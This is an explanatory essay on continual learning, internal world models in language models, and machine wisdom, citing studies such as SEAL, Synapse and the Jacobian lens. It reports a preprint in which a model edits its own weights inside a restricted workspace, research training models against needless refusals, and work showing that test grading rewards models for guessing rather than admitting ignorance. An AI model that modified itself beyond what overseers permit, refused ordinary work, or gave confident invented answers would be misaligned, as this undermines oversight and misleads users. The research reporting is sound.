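A firm can avoid forgetting altogether by keeping new knowledge in a database, such as its file of corrections, that software searches for relevant passages. The wording stays exact, and an employee can correct or delete an entry. But the software may not find the right entry, and the model may not use it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on questions about invented events, a group of methods that retrieve linked facts averaged only 17% on the same small Llama model. The model declined to answer 73% of the time, even when the facts were there.

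Software doesn't have to search its records if they all fit in the model's input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. A job that produces 10,000 words of emails, documents and conversation a day would fill that in 150 working days. That is enough for handling travel claims, but the record of a whole career would have to be summarised, which loses details. The model also has to process the record again for new answers, though developers can reuse some of that computation.

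Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, is a middle option between giving a model notes and updating its weights. A small memory network runs beside the main model and changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. This protects the main model's abilities and takes much less computation than a huge input. But the memory network has a limited number of weights, so eventually it also has to overwrite some of what it has stored.

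### Models that write their own lessons

Students often rewrite a lecture as notes before an exam because the raw transcript is hard to learn from. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do something similar. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A program fine-tunes the model on that list with a LoRA module.
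3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to the best answers.

This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own lists worked better than lists by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a test on ARC puzzles, a small model learned to choose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. It then solved the puzzle in 72.5% of its attempts, compared with 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model could solve them with the right training.

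SEAL also forgets. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL doesn't check what each update erases, so successive updates can overwrite earlier lessons. STABLE adds a gate that tests how much each update makes the model forget, then accepts the update, scales it down or rejects it. This limits forgetting, but the model doesn't learn the lesson in a rejected update.

Zheng and colleagues' method, Synapse, has a separate model write the lessons. To make sure that no model could know the facts already, the team at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including elections, a typhoon and a football World Cup. GPT-4.1 turned the facts into news articles and practice questions, each with a good answer and a bad one, such as an outdated fact or a needless refusal. Smaller models learned to predict the articles and then to prefer the good answers. After 542 new facts, they scored as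 follows on questions about the events:

| Model | Facts supplied in the input | Facts trained into the weights with Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Supplying the facts in the input worked better than Synapse for recalling a single fact, especially an exact number such as the typhoon's wind speed. Synapse's advantage was greatest on questions about an event's consequences. Part of that advantage may come from training models not to refuse needlessly, which Synapse does, since the models with facts in their input declined to answer 44% of these questions. Synapse did best overall when the model could also look up ten facts.

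The training was inefficient. For 542 facts, GPT-4.1 wrote 235,000 words of articles, or about 430 words per fact, and the team used some 28,000 practice examples, whereas a football fan needs to hear only once who won the World Cup. The models also learned all the facts in one batch, so the result doesn't show whether learning next month's news would make them forget this month's. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledge the controlled setting and have not yet tested Synapse as a system for continuous updates from real news.

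### Models that change themselves in use

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues from the University of Illinois and five other American universities let a model edit its own weights directly. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming workspace that contained its weights. The workspace blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare an edited version with the original. The software then tested the edit once on problems set aside for testing, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

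In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, each answered eight times. Another edit gained 4.0 points. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout the network. Afterwards, fewer answers ran out of space. The original model tended to repeat itself, and in one case wrote the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The edit therefore seems to have helped more by reducing repetition than by improving the model's mathematics.

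Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use only rose from session to session. But every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the model never built on its earlier edits. A later edit could also have turned out worse than the one it replaced. The sessions were closer to several independent attempts at a repair than to cumulative learning from experience.

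The team also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, along with some in other matrices. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, from 58.5% before the damage, but capping the faulty matrix alone would have restored it to 55.0%. The undamaged model diagnosed the fault well, but it was working on a copy rather than on itself. When versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters tried to edit their own weights, they broke themselves, and the version with 2 billion made no edit.

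The result comes from a preprint, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November. It also describes similar work from MIT earlier that month, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, again by stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself, so such edits may work mainly when a model has one specific fault that is easy to find.

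Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, used ordinary training steps, but during the task itself. Their world model, developed at New York University with LeCun as a co-author, turns an image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change the list. An agent that uses it repeats four steps:

1. It plans a series of actions that should bring the predicted state close to the goal.
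2. It carries out only the beginning of the plan.
3. It compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts a small part of the model's weights to reduce the error.
4. It makes a new plan with the adjusted model.

Adaptation needs no labels or rewards, because the model's prediction can be checked against the next image. In a simulated block-pushing task, it nearly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar shapes. With 1,000 training examples of a single shape, adaptation raised success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%. Without adaptation, a model trained on 16 times as many examples reached 43.5%. In timing tests on a similar task, each adjustment took at most 0.03 seconds. The gains were modest when the researchers changed the colour of the block or the reference marker, perhaps because the model relied on colour to tell the two apart.

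A follow-up, *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* (2026), found a weakness in the loop. The planner judges a plan by where it ends, but the agent carries out only the beginning. If a plan is made with the adjusted model, its correction can therefore fall in later steps, which the next plan replaces before the agent reaches them. The follow-up instead uses the frozen model to plan and the adjusted model to find the command that should have the intended effect.

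AdaJEPA's experiments took place in simulation, and each attempt began with a fresh copy of the same pretrained model. This prevents forgetting across attempts, but only by discarding everything the model learned during each one.

### A controller that decides what to learn

Dupoux and colleagues regard adaptations of this kind as minor variations on a rigid system. They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they become attuned to the sounds of their native language, and as language models do in pretraining. It works well with large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at and can't easily separate causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it usually needs many attempts and a well-defined reward.

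System A and System B could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A could give System B a compact description of its surroundings and a world model for planning, and reward it for exploring whatever is still hard to predict. System B could collect the data that System A needs, for example by turning a camera or moving an object to see what happens.

System M, the controller, would control when the agent observes, acts, plans or learns. It would receive only summary signals, such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and would open and close connections between the senses, a memory of past events and the other two systems. In the travel-claims example, System M might detect that the assistant's predictions about foreign invoices had become unreliable. It would then switch the assistant from processing those invoices to asking a colleague, store the answer, and replay it that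 night among older cases. Dupoux and colleagues propose setting System M's rules before the agent starts learning, as evolution might have done. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but argue that a controller with fixed rules could support this too.

They name three roadblocks:

- Research on learning is split into subfields, so methods for observation and for action rarely work together.
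- Human experts, not the machine, manage the learning.
- Nobody has an effective method for building all three systems at scale, since each depends on the others to work properly.

Their answer to the last of these is to imitate evolution. An agent would live a whole simulated life, in which Systems A and B learned under a fixed System M. A program would score that life and adjust the starting state of all three systems for the next one. Each life would provide one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions. If a simulator could run a five-year childhood 1,000 times faster than real time, each life would take about 44 hours, and a million lives would keep 10,000 machines busy for six months. Rich companies could afford that, but no one has a simulator detailed enough to stand in for a childhood.

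Researchers have already built some parts of the architecture. MuZero and Dreamer, two game-playing systems, combine a learned world model with learning from action. Other programs each do a narrow part of System M's job, such as choosing their own training examples, replaying surprising experiences more often, or deciding how long to plan. The complete architecture is still only what Dupoux and colleagues call a "blueprint", and they think fully autonomous learning across many fields is "probably decades away".

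The proposal is therefore a hypothesis about what is missing, and it has not yet produced a system that learns better than the alternatives. One test Dupoux and colleagues suggest is to count how many trials a machine needs to learn a new video game. GPT-6 Astra has since roughly matched good human players on the ARC-AGI-3 games without anything like a System M. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that people designed the software that managed Astra's memory, which is the kind of outside help they object to.

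### Whether the weights have to change

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would not be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Sutton makes the most general argument, the big world hypothesis, which implies that learning can never stop. But Amodei expected the problem to be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in 2026.

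A third group, including Lambert, doubts that companies need a special solution. If long inputs and good notes make an assistant seem to learn, customers won't care where it stores the lessons. Changing the weights also has drawbacks for customers. A firm can read a file of corrections and delete a mistake, but it can't easily inspect an altered network, and it would have to test the assistant again after each update.

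The experiments only partly settle whether notes are enough. Zheng and colleagues found that training helped more than notes with the consequences of new facts, but in Lampinen and colleagues' tests, putting facts in the input usually worked better than fine-tuning. The training material may explain the difference, because fine-tuning did much better in those tests once the material spelled out inferences, as Synapse's articles and practice questions do at length. Notes seem better for exact details and rules that change often, while training is more promising for knowledge that has to influence many later judgments, if the material is well prepared.

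It is harder to say how far notes can replace practice. A new accountant can read in an hour which invoices need a second signature, but learning which ones look suspicious may take years, and she may never be able to write down how she does it. If she can't, a machine might have to change its weights to learn the same judgement. None of these studies tested such a skill over months of real work, so they don't show that weight updates are necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory, but their definition treats outside notes as a workaround, so the score doesn't show that weight updates are necessary either.

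Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December, that looks wrong if "solved" means that a large model in everyday use keeps updating its weights without losing its old skills. In the year's most relevant experiments, Synapse's models learned a single batch of facts, the Illinois model returned to its original weights for every session, and AdaJEPA started over on every attempt. Fan and colleagues' preprint still describes frozen models as the norm. Douglas has a better case if well-managed notes count as a satisfying solution, since Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on such notes, although those games are short. Amodei's weaker claim has held up better. Rehearsal greatly reduced forgetting in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, and replacing a few idle units kept Dohare and colleagues' networks able to learn, but neither team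 tested its method on a large model over months of use.

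## Studies of what models represent inside

Even if a neural network never forgets, it may have learned local rules instead of a general model of a domain. Either can produce correct answers on a test, provided there are enough rules to cover it. Similarly, one taxi driver may know how a city's streets connect, while another has memorised thousands of separate rules, such as "coming from the station, turn left at the church". Both take the same routes on an ordinary day, but when roadworks close a bridge, the first driver finds another way and the second may get lost.

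LeCun's complaint that language models lack world models is about this difference, and ordinary test scores can't settle it. Researchers use three other methods:

- **Probing.** They train a small separate program, called a probe, to read a fact from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it works.
- **Intervening.** They change the activations so that they encode a different fact, and check whether the output changes to match.
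- **Testing transfer.** They put the network in a situation that a general model would cover but local rules might not, such as a detour.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may not use that information, which researchers can test with interventions. A powerful probe may also compute some of the information itself, and running the same probe on an untrained network helps check for this.

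### A game board in a network that saw only moves

In the board game Othello, each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of the squares where players had put their discs. The network only had to predict the next move, and never saw a board or the rules. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

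The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% wrong using activations from the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probe had failed. The network stores squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. Since the players alternate, "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no single weighted sum can recover the colours on both players' turns. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works well. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong concept.

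To find out whether the network used its board, Li's team altered the activations *x* in small steps:

*x* ← *x* − α ∂L/∂*x*

L is the difference between the probe's output and a board with one square changed, and α is the step size. The team had to repeat this update in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restored part of the original board. It then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. On boards that no legal game could produce, they averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

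Krakauer and colleagues still think there is only weak evidence that the board causes the predictions. That is hard to reconcile with these interventions, especially those on impossible boards, which can't have appeared in training. Their stronger objection draws on a later analysis that described the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", in which many local rules might each fill in part of the board. Two findings fit this description. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a single-layer network, which has little room to replay a game move by move. The study that found the "mine" and "yours" code also found hints of several separate circuits for predicting legal moves near the end of a game. The network therefore represents the board and uses that representation, but it may not have the few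 simple rules a person would use to update a board.

### Good predictions from a wrong map

Keyon Vafa and his colleagues designed a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on taxi rides through a city. Two different routes to the same intersection leave a driver with the same options, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. A network trained on random walks scored 100% when the researchers looked only at the next turn, but 50% when they also considered longer continuations. For instance, the network might allow a left turn after either route, but a second left turn after only one of them.

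The team also tested two of Li's Othello networks, which had the same design but different training data. During games, the researchers replaced a network's move with another legal one, much like sending a taxi on a detour.

| Network | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, 20 million random games | 0.01% illegal moves | Near-perfect games despite detours |
| Othello, about 110,000 championship games | 5.17% illegal moves | Failed immediately after a detour |
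| Taxi rides, random walks | 100% when only the next turn counts | 50% when longer continuations count |

The random games included positions that no expert would reach, but there were also almost 200 times as many random games as championship games, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the variety or the amount of data made the difference. The comparison does show that probing has limits. Li's probes got only 9.4% of squares wrong when reading the board from the championship network's best layer, yet that network failed when given a detour.

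Vafa and colleagues reached a similar result with planetary orbits in 2025. Their transformer predicted the planets' paths well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A network can learn the shape of an orbit from many examples without learning the law that produces it, which leaves it with little it can apply to a new physics problem.

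Also in 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture. Some came from a website where people had "bred" pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce one of the finished pictures. In a bred network, a single weight might control a meaningful feature, such as how far a mouth is open. Ordinary training tended to split such features into unrelated pieces and mix them with other features, which Kumar and colleagues call a fractured, entangled representation. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it could make them worse at generalising and at continual learning. This hypothesis can't be confirmed by studying networks that each draw one picture. A language model has to produce billions of different sentences, so reusing its parts would help it much more.

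Researchers built each of these small networks for one purpose, but the results refute two popular arguments about larger models. The Othello network learned a world model from random games, so a system that only predicts the next token can have one. The taxi network predicted well with an inconsistent map, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that a system has a sound world model. A frontier model learns about thousands of domains, some from plentiful and varied text and others from a few thousand similar documents, and it would be surprising if it modeled them all equally well. A firm that wants to know whether its assistant understands the travel-claims procedure should therefore test it on a case where the usual steps are blocked, such as a large claim filed while the department head is on leave.

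### A shared space of concepts in commercial models

Nobody can write down the correct picture of the world, so researchers can't check a frontier model's internal picture against it. They can still ask whether the model uses the same internal concept for many purposes, as a general model would, or has a separate rule for each.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Claude models made by Anthropic, their employer. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The final list determines the next token, but those in the middle layers are hard to read. The team's method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to a middle list would affect what the model says at that point or later:

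J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_middle

Here *h*_middle is the list for one token in a middle layer, and *h*_final is the final list for that token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects that occur in only one context. Multiplying a middle list by J and applying the model's usual last step ranks the words that the list makes the model more likely to output, even if the model never outputs them.

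Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

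Swapping the animals started to work about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. If swapping the animals changed the answer only because the pattern for "spider" contains a little of the pattern for "8", both kinds of swap should have started to work at the same depth. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order.

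The test most relevant to the debate about general models and local rules used one swap for many questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, and swaps of number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may not read them properly.

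The shared space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and much of what the model does bypasses it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this space after the model read a Spanish passage and asked it to name a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest concepts in the space at every token. Sonnet 4.5 still did well on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging a text's tone, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they did this across enough layers. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written text then held the intermediate results.

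Krakauer and colleagues wanted internal evidence that a network uses a few concepts across many problems. The France and China swaps provide such evidence from commercial models rather than a board-game network. They don't show that the model's representation of France is correct or consistent, so they measure something different from Vafa's tests.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the finding through "consciously accessible" thoughts in people. The more cautious research paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. It doesn't claim that all reasoning passes through the shared space, or that models reproduce the full brain architecture described by global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. The lens can only name concepts that have a single-token name, so it shows "prompt injection" as two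 separate words, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. The researchers can't make sense of some of its readings.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the finding, and their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory call the finding a landmark, but point to important differences from people, including the lack of a body and of a lasting memory of events. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in some such space, but not that it has every property claimed for it. In some of his prompts, swapping the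 intermediate concept worked no better than swapping the answer, so the evidence for separate steps may be weaker in some models. He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

### Why more observations may not reveal a cause

A probe observes a network and an intervention experiments on it. A machine that learns about the world faces the same distinction. Suppose a hospital's records cover 200 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

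| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 59 of 100 (59%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who take it recover less often overall because they were sicker to begin with. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. If the records leave out severity, a learner sees only that 59% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 80% of those who didn't. A harmful drug that lowered everyone's chance of recovery from 80% to 59% would produce the same records. Data from a million more patients would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

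An experiment can distinguish the helpful drug from the harmful one. If a coin flip determines who gets the drug, both groups will have about the same number of severe cases. If the drug is helpful, 72.5% of patients will then recover with it and 65% without it. If it is harmful, the rates will still be 59% with it and 80% without it. This is why Dupoux and colleagues want machines that act as well as observe.

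A language model can read the report of such a trial, which contains information that no quantity of hospital records could provide. But nobody has published a trial of, for example, one particular firm's new approval rule, and most everyday causal knowledge never appears in a research paper. Hundreds of patients may also say on forums that the drug made them worse. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both the forum posts and the trial report, each in its own context, and doesn't require it to decide which is right. Only a transfer test can show whether the model applies the trial's result to a new patient.

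### Predicting the gist of what happens next

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that tries to predict every pixel of a video has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and rarely useful. As Transformer explains, a JEPA compresses its input into a more abstract state and predicts that state instead. In a version for video, training works roughly like this:

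1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for a hidden or later part.
3. A predictor tries to work out the second list from the first.
4. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predicted list closer to the actual one.

With this method, both encoders could produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions perfect without the system learning anything. Developers have to prevent this, for example by updating the second encoder only slowly or by adding a penalty when different videos get lists that are too similar. A language model doesn't have this problem, because its target is a real token that it can't change.

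To control a robot, the predictor also needs the robot's action as an input. The system can then plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to the encoded picture of the goal. AdaJEPA, a member of this family, does this in simulation.

V-JEPA 2, a version from Meta, has done this outside a simulation. Transformer reports that a robot using it learned to move specific objects on command, although it had never seen them before. This is the kind of transfer that Vafa's taxi network lacked, since a list of rules for familiar objects wouldn't have covered new ones. But moving an object is a short task with a visible goal. LeCun's company AMI Labs wants world models that also work for abstract goals such as entering a new market, which can't be shown to a planner as a picture. Transformer notes that planning with such models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.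 The robot result makes JEPA a serious candidate for physical skills, but it doesn't show that language models couldn't acquire the same skills or that JEPA would do better at office work.

### Whether errors pile up

LeCun also argues that language models are bound to fail at long outputs because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in 1,000, that chance is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000.

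The usual reply is that models can notice mistakes and correct them. If a model made one error per 1,000 tokens but repaired 99% of them before they did any harm, the effective rate would be one in 100,000, and a 5,000-token answer would succeed 95% of the time. The Mythos preview's 80% success rate on METR's roughly three-hour software tasks supports this reply. If such a task takes 10,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would require an error rate of about one in 45,000 tokens. It is more plausible that the model makes mistakes more often than that and fixes most of them, for example after running its code and reading the error message.

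Gurnee and colleagues also saw signs that models register some mistakes internally. When they told a model not to think about something and it failed, the word "damn" appeared in the lens. But a model may detect an error without correcting it, and it can only detect errors that conflict with other information it has or receives. For example, a taxi driver whose mental map includes a bridge that doesn't exist won't notice the error until reaching the river.

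Errors also accumulate when a JEPA plans far ahead, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. AdaJEPA deals with this by carrying out only the beginning of a plan and then observing the result. A language model does something similar when it runs the program it is writing after every few changes. For both kinds of system, errors are most likely to accumulate in tasks that provide such feedback only at the end.

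## Wisdom as a psychological ability and as a test for machines

A model that detects its own error and carries on anyway lacks metacognition, which psychologists count as part of wisdom. Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, and it includes knowing what one doesn't know. Psychologists have developed several ways of scoring wisdom, though it can seem too vague to test.

### How psychologists score wisdom

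The Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. Researchers give participants a short dilemma, ask them to think aloud, and transcribe what they say. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, asked what a person could consider and do on realising, late in life or earlier, that they had not achieved what they once wanted. Trained students then compared each transcript with an ideal answer on a scale from 1 to 7, with two raters for each of five criteria:

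| Criterion | What a good answer shows | Correlation between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | An understanding of how people and their lives vary | 0.68 |
| Procedural knowledge | Ways of dealing with such problems | 0.72 |
| Life-span contextualism | Attention to the person's age and circumstances | 0.47 |
| Value relativism | Acceptance that people have different priorities | 0.61 |
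| Managing uncertainty | Awareness that the advice could turn out wrong | 0.53 |

Unlike most exams, a wisdom test can reward a participant for adding that lives differ so much that it is hard to advise even a close friend.

The raters often disagreed about single criteria, but their ten ratings together gave a more consistent total, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 (1 would be perfect consistency). For a different dilemma, *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* reports an alpha above 0.70. This level of consistency is enough for comparing groups but not for ranking individuals. In the study by Glück and colleagues, 47 people whom others had nominated as wise averaged 3.17, and 47 comparison participants averaged 2.62. An alpha of 0.85 implies a typical error of about 0.4 points in one person's score, which is most of that gap. Alpha measures only how well the ratings of one answer agree, so it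 doesn't show that the same person would answer a second dilemma equally wisely. When the researchers took education and vocabulary into account, the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. This is a reason for caution in giving the test to language models, which have large vocabularies.

Other measures of wisdom assess somewhat different things. Wise-reasoning measures score how people think through social conflicts, including whether they recognise the limits of their knowledge, seek out other viewpoints, combine them, and allow for change. Questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which is a problem because a wise person is unlikely to claim to be wise. The Berlin score's correlations with three questionnaires were only 0.23 to 0.30, so it shares at most 9% of its variation with any of them. A machine could therefore do well on one measure of wisdom and badly on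 another.

The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues surveyed wisdom researchers to find out what theories of wisdom share. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, the resulting common wisdom model has two components, moral aspiration and perspectival metacognition. Perspectival metacognition includes balancing viewpoints, considering the context and knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

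Judith Glück objects that this describes wise reasoning in a laboratory better than wise behaviour. In Glück (2020), *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, she writes that after twenty years of research she could give an answer that raters would probably score as wise, yet she still yells and slams doors, or would like to, in family conflicts and useless meetings. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* notes a finding that supports her distinction, that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it belongs to someone else.

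### The cardiologist and her junior colleague

Grossmann also helped write the most detailed proposal for wise machines, with co-authors who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving problems that calculation can't solve. They distinguish seven reasons why it may fail:

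| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Siblings must weigh an inheritance against their relationship |
| Transformative | The choice changes what the person wants | A couple decides whether to have a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them sensible probabilities | A consultant plans for an election years away |
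| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start change the result | A farmer wants to know the weather on a day next year |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | A shop sets prices while its customers' habits shift |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | A doctor sees symptoms she has never met before |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take too much computing | A chess player looks for the perfect opening move |

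People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, each of which suggests something to do. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb. Others are narratives, in which a person builds a causal story of the situation, or formal procedures such as a risk score. These strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" give opposite advice, though each is sound in some situations. People use metacognitive strategies to decide which object-level strategy to follow.

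One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she doesn't understand. Her metacognition has three jobs:

1. **Input seeking.** Daphne recognises that her usual strategies don't fit this case and that a junior colleague knows more about the patient's history, so she asks him.
2. **Conflict resolution.** "Trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" now give different advice. She considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant, decides that it doesn't, and adopts his view.
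3. **Outcome monitoring.** Before acting, she checks that the result makes sense. If his plan included a drug that had once made this patient seriously ill, she would think again.

Daphne is wise because she can tell when to defer to junior colleagues and when not to. A cardiologist who always deferred to them would be as dangerous as one who never did.

Johnson and colleagues think machines are weak at this kind of management, but they have narrowed the claim. In a May 2025 preprint, they wrote that AI systems struggle with metacognition in general. In the published article, they say the systems are weak at perspectival metacognition in particular, and they list several things models can already do. For example, models can sort mathematics problems by the method that solves them, and on easier problems they can judge whether a step led in the right direction. The narrower claim is better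 supported, but it concerns the part of metacognition that is hardest to test.

According to the article, wise metacognition should make machines more reliable in new situations, better at explaining themselves, easier to cooperate with and safer. The article also gives two reasons such metacognition may be hard to produce.

The first concerns training, which usually rewards a model's output rather than the reasoning behind it. A model could therefore learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. One proposed remedy is to ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only if both are right.

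The second concerns architecture. A squirrel won't learn to talk however much language it hears, and current models may similarly lack the built-in structure for reflecting on their thoughts, because they produce one token at a time and their later layers send nothing back to earlier ones. This argument is weakened by the fact that a model's output becomes part of its input, so words such as "this can't be right" can influence everything it writes next. Johnson and colleagues also note that models plan ahead to some extent, for example when they rhyme. GPT-6 Astra's later success at ARC-AGI-3 required it to give up wrong guesses about the rules, which is a simple form of outcome monitoring. However, those games give quick feedback, which most of the seven kinds of problem lack.

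### When guessing pays

The most familiar failure of machine metacognition is inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining explains why such errors occur. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned, and a date that appeared only once in the training text is hard to tell from an invented one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of facts that appear only once sets a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This doesn't explain why later training fails to teach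 the model to say "I don't know".

Their answer is that developers and testers grade models like students in an exam. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Most tests set *k* to zero, so the expected score is simply *p*, and even a wild guess beats admitting ignorance. A penalty changes this:

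| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

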